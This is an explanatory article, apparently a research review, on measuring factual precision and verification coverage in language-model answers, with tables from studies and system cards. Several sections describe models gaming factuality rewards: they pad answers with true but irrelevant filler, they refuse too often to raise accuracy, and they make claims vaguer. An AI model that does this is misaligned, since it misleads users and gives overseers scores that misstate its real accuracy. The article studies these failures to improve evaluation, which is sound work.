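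The same training taught the model to say "I don't know". On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the team told the model to guess, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so it had learned when to decline but hardly any new facts.

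Models can also decline too many questions. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) describes a method that probes what a model knows before letting it answer. The method raised precision substantially, but models using it often answered fewer than 30% of the HotpotQA questions, while the original models answered over 90% of questions in most tests.

### True statements about something else

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also trained the model by reinforcement learning with several rewards. The win rate in the table is how often GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer better than the original model's.

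| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and number of supported claims | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the most precise and most detailed answers also had the lowest win rate. The team read its answers and found that it had added general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

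Rewarding precision alone did not shorten the answers in this experiment, probably because the team divided the number of supported claims by the total number of claims plus one. With this formula, an answer with one claim scored 0.5 if the claim was supported, and an answer with fifty claims scored 0.98 if all of them were.

Chen, Asai and colleagues saw a similar loss of quality when they used VeriScore as the reward. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge model prefers its answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. They also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence did not contradict, so that inconclusive claims would carry no penalty. That model also drifted towards correct but less relevant statements.

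### Vague language

Researchers do not appear to have shown a model learning to phrase content so that the extractor skips it. The closest evidence is from Chen, Asai and colleagues, who report that the model trained on VeriScore tended to produce "high-level, trivially true statements" in place of informative details. They give an example but no counts. An extractor can still list a trivially true statement as a claim, so this behavior is closer to padding than to evading the check. A direct test would count the unverifiable statements in a model's answers before and after training.

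Developers can also raise precision by deliberately making claims vaguer. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*, built a program that edits a finished answer claim by claim. For example, if the evidence shows that a treaty was signed in Geneva but does not confirm the year, the program can remove the year. On 11,705 claims from GPT-5.4, this raised precision from 92.3% to 98.7%. Refusing whole answers achieved 98.3% but kept only 63% of the claims. The vaguer claims still went to the checker, so this experiment does not show what happens when the extractor drops them.

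Grading instructions can favor vagueness too. Valjakka and colleagues' correctness prompt told judges to mark a vague wrong answer as incorrect but not as a hallucination. A model that replaced a wrong city with "somewhere in the north" could therefore lower its hallucination rate without getting any more answers right.

Some developers design the reward to penalize irrelevant or unverifiable claims. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, an answer gets −1 if its claims fall below set thresholds for relevance or verifiability. Otherwise, each correct claim earns 0.4 and each incorrect one loses 0.6, so adding a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be right. When the developers raised the penalty per claim until correct claims earned nothing, the model became too cautious and its content recall fell.

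### F1@K

VeriScore discourages very short answers by combining precision with a substitute for content recall, a method that Song and colleagues took from SAFE. For an answer with *S* supported claims out of *T* extracted,

P = S / T

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

If *S* is 0, the score is 0. *K* is the number of supported claims needed for full recall, and a model's VeriScore is its average F1@K over all prompts. The table shows hypothetical answers with *K* set to 20.

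| Supported | Extracted | P | R | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 25 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Under F1@K, two correct claims no longer earn a high score. But when K is 20, ten claims with no errors score the same as 20 supported claims mixed with 20 unsupported ones, and many readers would prefer the shorter answer. A refusal scores 0, as does an answer in which every claim is false, so a model can't raise its score by saying that it doesn't know.

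The answer in the last row scores 1.0 however much unverifiable text surrounds its 20 claims, because opinions, advice and vague statements count toward neither *S* nor *T*. F1@K also doesn't measure relevance, so an answer with two facts about the right person and 18 about immigration law would score 1.0 as well.

Researchers also disagree about *K*. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026) follows Song and colleagues in using the median number of extracted claims. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, which is usually lower and makes full recall easier to reach. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues call *K* "semi-arbitrary" and report the number of supported claims instead. *VeriFact* (2025) offers a benchmark with reference facts, so evaluators can measure recall against those facts rather than *K*.

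Rewarding coverage alone causes the opposite problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models trained to satisfy a checklist of points covered more of the list, but their answers became longer, less accurate and less relevant. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) reduces this problem by adding a precision reward that, unlike F1@K, requires each part of an answer to be necessary as well as correct.

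### A test with a complete list of facts

Measuring content recall exactly requires a complete list of the facts an answer should contain. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, derived such lists from Formula 1 timing data. Models received data from a race and explained a decision, such as when a driver stopped for new tyres. For each decision, a program listed the relevant facts, including the laps on which drivers stopped, the tyre types and the time gained. Six models explained a sample of 207 decisions in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows the Portuguese results. The F1 score combines precision with content recall.

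| Model | Precision | Content recall | F1 | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 | 4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 | 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 | 5.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 | 11.7 |

Santillana emphasizes that the most precise model, grok-4.3, has the lowest F1, but grok-4.3 leads GPT-5.5 in precision by only 0.001. If GPT-5.5 had been slightly ahead, the most precise model would have ranked second by F1, as the most precise model did in English and Spanish.

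Other comparisons do not depend on such a small difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest precision in Portuguese but by far the highest recall. Grok-4.3's answers also changed much more between languages than their precision did. From Spanish to Portuguese, they shrank from 6.8 claims to 4.3 and content recall fell from 0.710 to 0.462, while precision fell by only 0.014.

Santillana then tested whether the models were leaving facts out because nobody had asked for them. Five of the models were given a new prompt, in English, with an instruction to state every fact the data supported. Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. Precision held steady or rose for all five, so that score alone would not have shown the fall in recall. This fall is odd, and the result needs repeating. Facts stated in an answer can also be counted as missing when claim extraction fails.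 Santillana found that such failures had briefly reversed a ranking in earlier scoring, and rescored the answers.

A second test used US weather forecasts, with 150 records per language and the same models except Claude. In all three languages, grok-4.3 was the most precise but did not have the highest F1. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least precise in every language, yet it had the highest F1 in English and Spanish and the lowest in Portuguese. Low precision does not reliably mean better coverage, so an evaluator has to measure both.

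Even here, the precision score missed some errors, because the extractor recognizes only certain types of fact, such as pit stops and finishing positions. One model named a driver who did not appear in the data and credited him with a swing in the title fight. The extractor had no category for either claim, so the model's precision was still perfect.

### Five training methods retested

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya and colleagues retested five training methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and FactGRPO (the method from *Learning to Reason for Factuality*).

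The team first tried to repeat each of the five methods in its original setup but could not fully reproduce any of them. FLAME improved factual precision, as reported, but judges preferred its answers to those of a conventionally trained model only 37.7% of the time, not the reported 51.2%. FactAlign's released model scored 2.7 points above its starting model, while a version the team retrained without some of the original data scored 2.6 points below its own starting model.

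KnowRL's gain did reproduce, but only because its accuracy measure leaves out refusals. On 500 questions, accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%.

| | Before KnowRL | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 51 | 465 |
| Questions answered | 449 | 35 |
| Correct answers | 9 | 2 |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 2.00% | 5.71% |

The trained model made far fewer errors, but it also lost seven of its nine correct answers. KnowRL's reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, answering scores 3*p* − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever *p* is below two thirds. For a model that gets 2% of these questions right, refusing would score higher on nearly every question.

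Amatya and colleagues then applied all five methods to one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and tested each one on the same four datasets. The table gives the results for biographies.

| Model | Claims per answer | Supported | Precision | Precision after relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 |
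| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 |

FAITH has the highest precision because it writes almost nothing. It was trained on short answers to quiz-like questions, and its average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. On the general instructions, the original model's precision was 0.618. FAITH's is either 0.101 or 0.781, depending on whether answers without claims count.

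FLAME's improvement on short questions came from refusing more of them. The original model answered 188 of 1,000 questions and got 34 right, or 18.1% of its answers. FLAME answered 149 and got 32 right, or 21.5%.

Supported but irrelevant claims, which the team calls "filler", appeared in roughly two fifths of the biographies from every method that produced long answers. When the team asked an early FactGRPO model about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, it said it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for factual precision. That early run left out the relevance reward, but the reward is worth at most 0.1, too little to offset the gain from filler.

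However, filler was already common before training. The relevance filter lowered the original model's precision on biographies by 6.8 points, more than for any of the trained models. Since the filter also removes many relevant claims, the real effect of filler is probably smaller.

Only two improvements on the long-form datasets were statistically significant, both on biographies and both after the team had removed irrelevant claims. FAITH improved in precision, and FactGRPO's F1@K rose from 0.325 to 0.342 with *K* set to 20. When the team added FactGRPO's own answers to the pool used to calculate *K*, *K* rose to 23 and FactGRPO's gain was no longer significant. A different pool, which included five versions of FAITH, would have set *K* at 5 because the FAITH versions gave such short answers. The ranking also depended on whether the evidence came from web results or Wikipedia, as the earlier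 comparison showed.

These results do not show that the methods would fail with fuller training. The team used one 8-billion-parameter model, trained it once with each method, and updated only a small set of added weights. FactGRPO ran for 400 steps, about a tenth of the original training. In the original setup, this shorter run raised precision on biographies by 1.1 points, compared with 21.2 in the published study. The published gain also came with more supported claims and a win rate above 50%, so shorter answers and obvious filler do not easily explain it. But Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used versions of VeriScore to both train and test the model, and did not have people check the results.

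## How to report coverage alongside precision

Evaluators can prevent many of the misreadings described so far by publishing a few counts, most of which they already have, next to the score.

### A minimum report

The table gives a minimum report for systems A and B from the first section. The prompts, checker and dates are invented too.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 18 of 20 (90%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
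| Factual claims in the answers | 100 | 100 |
| Claims extracted for checking | 70 | 90 |
| Supported | 38 | 72 |
| Contradicted | 2 | 8 |
| Inconclusive | 30 | 10 |
| Precision on checked claims | 38/40 = 95% | 72/80 = 90% |
| Verification coverage | 40/100 = 40% | 80/100 = 80% |
| Possible range for overall accuracy | 38–98% | 72–92% |
| Extractor and judge | Model X, version 3, with published prompts | Same |
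| Evidence | Ten web search snippets per claim | Same |
| Dates of the searches | 1–3 October 2026 | Same |

The counts after each stage show where claims drop out. A loses 30 claims at extraction and another 30 in the search, so even a perfect search could raise its coverage only to 70%, compared with 90% for B.

Evaluators usually don't know how many factual claims the answers contain, but they can estimate coverage from a sample. Suppose people read some of A's answers from a larger test and find 200 factual claims, of which the extractor listed 140. The extractor then captures about 70% of A's claims, with a margin of error of about 6 points if the claims are independent. If the checker settles 40 of every 70 claims it receives, verification coverage is about 40%, give or take 4 points.

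Reporting a separate count for each of the three verdicts lets readers apply their own scoring rule. Kim and colleagues did something similar for citation checkers. Researchers disagree about whether a real paper cited with the wrong conference counts as a hallucinated citation, and the definition they choose changes which checker ranks first on HALLMARK. The team released a label for each type of error so that anyone can rescore the checkers under another definition.

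Readers can calculate the range for overall accuracy from the counts, but many will not. The range assumes that the verdicts are correct, so any human check of the verdicts should be reported beside it. AI developers already publish bounds for other tests. According to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some tests of dangerous capabilities to get an upper bound on what the model can do.

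The answer rate needs a note on how the evaluator scored refusals. When independent testers sent prompts to Claude Fable 5 through its API, Anthropic's safeguards blocked some of the prompts. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, testers could count a blocked prompt as a failure or retry it on another model, Claude Opus 4.8. If they retried, the score combined the results of both models.

The last three rows of the table help others repeat the test or understand why they get a different result. Companies can change the models they host, so Kim and colleagues treat their results as dated snapshots and mark the ones they collected in September instead of May. Sources change too. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Position*, propose a method for evaluating AI-written legal answers that includes storing or identifying the version of each source available on the date of the analysis. If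 the law later changes, the old question can stay in the benchmark as a test of the earlier law.

From this table, a careful author could write:

> The evidence supported 95% of the claims we could settle for system A and 90% for system B. But we could settle only 40% of A's claims, compared with 80% of B's, so these results do not show which system is more accurate.

A misleading version uses the same two percentages:

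> System A is more accurate than system B, with 95% of its claims correct compared with 90%.

The misleading version treats the 40 claims with verdicts as if they were all of A's claims.

### Comparing systems fairly

A fair comparison uses the same prompts and the same checker for every system. In the example, A declined two prompts that B answered. If those were the two hardest, B's score includes mistakes that A avoided by declining. The evaluator should therefore also give B's results on the 18 prompts that both systems answered.

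Scores from separate reports rarely come from the same checker. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns against directly comparing its safety scores with those in earlier cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change. The systems being compared may also have access to different sources. Some legal tools can use a private database that records how later courts treated a decision, and Taranukhin and Shwartz caution against a simple comparison between such a tool and one limited to public text.

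Even with a fixed procedure, coverage can vary from one test to the next. On HALLMARK, the false-positive rate of DeepSeek-R1 was 30 points lower on a second set of references than on the main set. But 180 of the 831 requests in the second set failed with technical errors, so the lower rate covers only the 651 references that got an answer. The rates of the other language models working from memory changed by no more than 9 points, so the failed requests may explain much of the drop.

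Evaluators can also compare systems at matched coverage, where the same share of each system's claims has a verdict. For example, they can lower B's coverage to A's by keeping only the checker's 40 most confident verdicts on B's claims. If 39 of those are "supported", B's precision at 40% coverage is 97.5%, and A no longer leads. This takes little effort, but it depends on the checker's confidence being meaningful and gives no information about either system's other 60 claims.

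The alternative is to raise A's coverage. Suppose experts settle another 40 of A's claims and find 28 of them true. A's precision falls to 66/80, or 82.5%, compared with 90% for B at the same coverage. The range for A's overall accuracy narrows to 66–86%, which still overlaps with B's 72–92%. Raising coverage takes more work, but it adds evidence about claims that were previously unsettled.

Kim and colleagues raised coverage by combining two checkers. They ran bibtex-updater first, then passed the references it left undecided to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The combination left no reference out, caught 99.0% of the hallucinated references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the real ones. Sonnet 4.6 alone had almost the same coverage but wrongly flagged 16.1% of the real references, so coverage cannot explain the difference. The comparison probably favors the combination, because bibtex-updater and the benchmark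 share an origin.

### Risk–coverage curves

When a system can decline to answer, a risk–coverage curve shows how its error rate changes as it declines more often. The evaluator sorts the answers by the system's confidence and drops the least confident first. Coverage here means the share of answers kept, which is different from verification coverage. Risk is the error rate among the answers kept. If the evaluator keeps *k* of *n* answers and *e* of those are wrong,

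coverage = k / n

risk = e / k

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and its fifth, eighth, ninth and tenth most confident answers are wrong.

| Answers kept | Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 4 | 40% |
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 6 | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 4 | 40% | 0 | 0% |

Risk falls because this model is usually less confident when it is wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to accuracy, dropping answers would leave the risk at about 40% on average.

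A published precision score is often a single point on such a curve. *Do I Really Know?* gives results for several versions of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA. Knowledge probing trains the model to decline questions it previously got wrong. With self-consistency, the model declines when its repeated answers disagree. VeriFY, the paper's own method, trains the model to test its first answer with a related question before deciding whether to respond.

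| Version | Questions answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.9% | 25.2% |
| VeriFY | 74.7% | 16.6% |
| Knowledge probing | 65.7% | 17.3% |
| Self-consistency | 33.8% | 5.0% |

VeriFY answers more questions than knowledge probing and makes slightly fewer errors per answer. Self-consistency has by far the lowest error rate but answers fewer than half as many questions as VeriFY. To compare those two at matched coverage, the researchers would need VeriFY's error rate on the 34% of questions it is most confident about.

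TriviaQA has an answer key, so the researchers can also count the correct answers each method lost. Self-consistency left about two thirds of the questions unanswered, and the original model had answered nearly half of those correctly.

Evaluators have no correct labels for claims that lack evidence, so they can draw system A's curve only up to 40% coverage. At full coverage, A's error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 62%. Unlike a question the model declines, which gives the reader no answer that could be wrong, a claim the checker cannot settle stays in the answer, and the reader may act on it. Dropping that claim from the evaluation lowers the reported risk without lowering the risk to the reader.

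### Weighting claims by importance or harm

Precision and coverage usually count every claim equally. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All claims are equal, but some claims are more equal than others*, argue that this makes evaluations misleading when vital information is wrong or missing. They built a benchmark of 6,733 queries with answers slightly altered to omit or falsify key information, and found that existing metrics were insensitive to these errors.

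If one of 20 correct claims becomes false, precision falls from 100% to 95%, whether the error is in the dose of a drug or the year of its approval. If the answer instead leaves out the dose, precision stays at 100%. Wanner and colleagues propose VITAL, a set of metrics that account for each claim's relevance and importance to the query. In their tests, these metrics detected errors in key information more reliably.

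Unchecked claims may include the most important ones. In an example from Taranukhin and Shwartz, someone has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A federal rule sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but another part of it allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. General statements about appeals are easy to confirm, but a claim about this person's deadline depends on the facts of their case, and a search may find nothing that settles it.

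Suppose an answer to that question makes nine background claims, all supported, and one inconclusive claim about the deadline. If each background claim has a weight of 1, the weight of the deadline claim affects coverage as follows:

| Weight of the deadline claim (invented) | Weighted precision | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9/10 = 90% |
| 5 | 100% | 9/14 = 64% |
| 10 | 100% | 9/19 = 47% |
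| 20 | 100% | 9/29 = 31% |

Weighting only the precision score would change nothing here, because the deadline claim has no verdict, so evaluators who use weights should apply them to coverage too.

The table also shows how much depends on the choice of weight. Taranukhin and Shwartz want task designers and legally trained reviewers to set the weights by a rubric published in advance, and to show how the results change under other weights. Their scheme rates background statements as low risk, claims that affect planning or paperwork as medium risk, and claims about matters such as deadlines, eligibility or detention as high risk. They leave testing the weights against harm to real users for later research. Their pilot used six prompts and 18 answers that they wrote themselves, so it shows how the labels work but not how often AI systems make these mistakes.

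Evaluators can also list the important claims instead of weighting them. Taranukhin and Shwartz propose a "warrant card" for each answer. It lists every claim that could plausibly change what the user does, the source offered for it, how well that source supports it, and why the claim could harm the user if it is unsupported. A reader can see from the card that the claim without a verdict is the one about the deadline, which a coverage figure of 90% or 47% does not show.

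### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

AI developers already publish some of the figures in the minimum report. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, reports both the percentage of claims in which a grading model with web access found a factual error and the percentage of answers with at least one major error. With browsing, GPT-5.2 Thinking had a hallucination rate below 1% in each of five areas, including law and finance.

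The card's section on hallucinations does not give the number of claims or mention claims that the grader could not settle. Read literally, its definition leaves such claims in the denominator and counts them as free of error. If the grader could not settle 10% of the claims, a reported error rate of 1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 1% to 11%.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measured whether an answer contained any error and whether it repeated the specific error that a user had flagged. The first measure depends on how much the model writes. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with 10 claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 26% chance. The hallucination section of Astra's card does not give the number of claims per answer or explain how the grader treats claims it cannot settle. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6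 Luna* (2026), an October update on two related models, has a hallucination section that lists only a test on user-flagged cases.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* gives a fuller breakdown for the short factual questions in SimpleQA. The figures below come from that paper, except for the last row, which can be calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
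| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Precision on answered questions | 46% | 24% |

A leaderboard based on the share of correct answers would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

Anthropic describes a smaller trade-off in its card for Claude Mythos 5.1. When asked factual questions it had to answer from memory, the model declined less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower. Users might prefer the newer model if they can easily check its answers, and the earlier one if errors would do a lot of harm.

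OpenAI's cards give less detail about long answers to ordinary requests, where inconclusive claims mainly arise. Outside reviewers could ask for that detail. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a review of transparency and reporting practices that also compared cards from OpenAI and Google.

### Objections to fuller reporting

Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that benchmark builders should resist single rankings, because separate scores show where a system fails and give developers less reason to pad answers with citations that support nothing. A leaderboard that needs a headline number can still print the other scores beside it. For HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, OpenAI gives a score adjusted for length, followed by the raw score and the average length. Readers can then see that the order of two models depends on the adjustment.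 GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Terra by 58.3 to 57.0 after the adjustment, but Terra, whose answers are about 30% longer, leads by 58.7 to 56.9 before it.

If a leaderboard shows only one figure, the share of all factual claims that the evidence supports is a cautious choice. It equals the lower end of the range for overall accuracy, so it would rank B above A. It has the same drawback as any score that counts inconclusive claims as errors, and padding can still raise it.

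Coverage often measures the checker more than the model, which is another objection to reporting it. On HALLMARK, coverage varied between checkers for the same references. But precision also depends on the checker, as the comparison between web results and Wikipedia showed, and evaluators still report it. When the same checker evaluates two systems' answers to the same prompts, a difference in coverage comes from what the systems wrote or from chance. It may only mean that one system wrote about more obscure subjects, so coverage is a poor measure of quality, but readers need it to know how much of the output the precision score applies to.

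Publishing the verdict counts, the number of extracted claims, the answer rate and the settings takes almost no work. Counting the claims that the extractor missed and auditing the claims without a verdict take much more.

Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a legal benchmark with 250 prompts would take 125 to 250 expert hours, plus setup time. It would have 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claims and sources, so each pair would take about five minutes, though they warn that hard items may take longer. LegalHalBench, an existing benchmark of legal answers, took a similar amount of professional review, at more than 200 hours. At five minutes each, auditing 30 of A's unchecked claims would take two and a half hours. Unchecked claims are often harder than average, but even at 20 minutes each, the audit would take only ten hours.

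Language models can reduce the cost by extracting claims and proposing labels. Taranukhin and Shwartz still want an expert to confirm each label for high-risk claims, because automatic judges can make the same kinds of mistakes as the systems they evaluate.

An evaluator who cannot do any human review can still publish coverage of the extracted claims. A's coverage is 40 of 70, or 57%. The evaluator should label this figure "coverage of extracted claims", because A's coverage of all its factual claims is only 40%.
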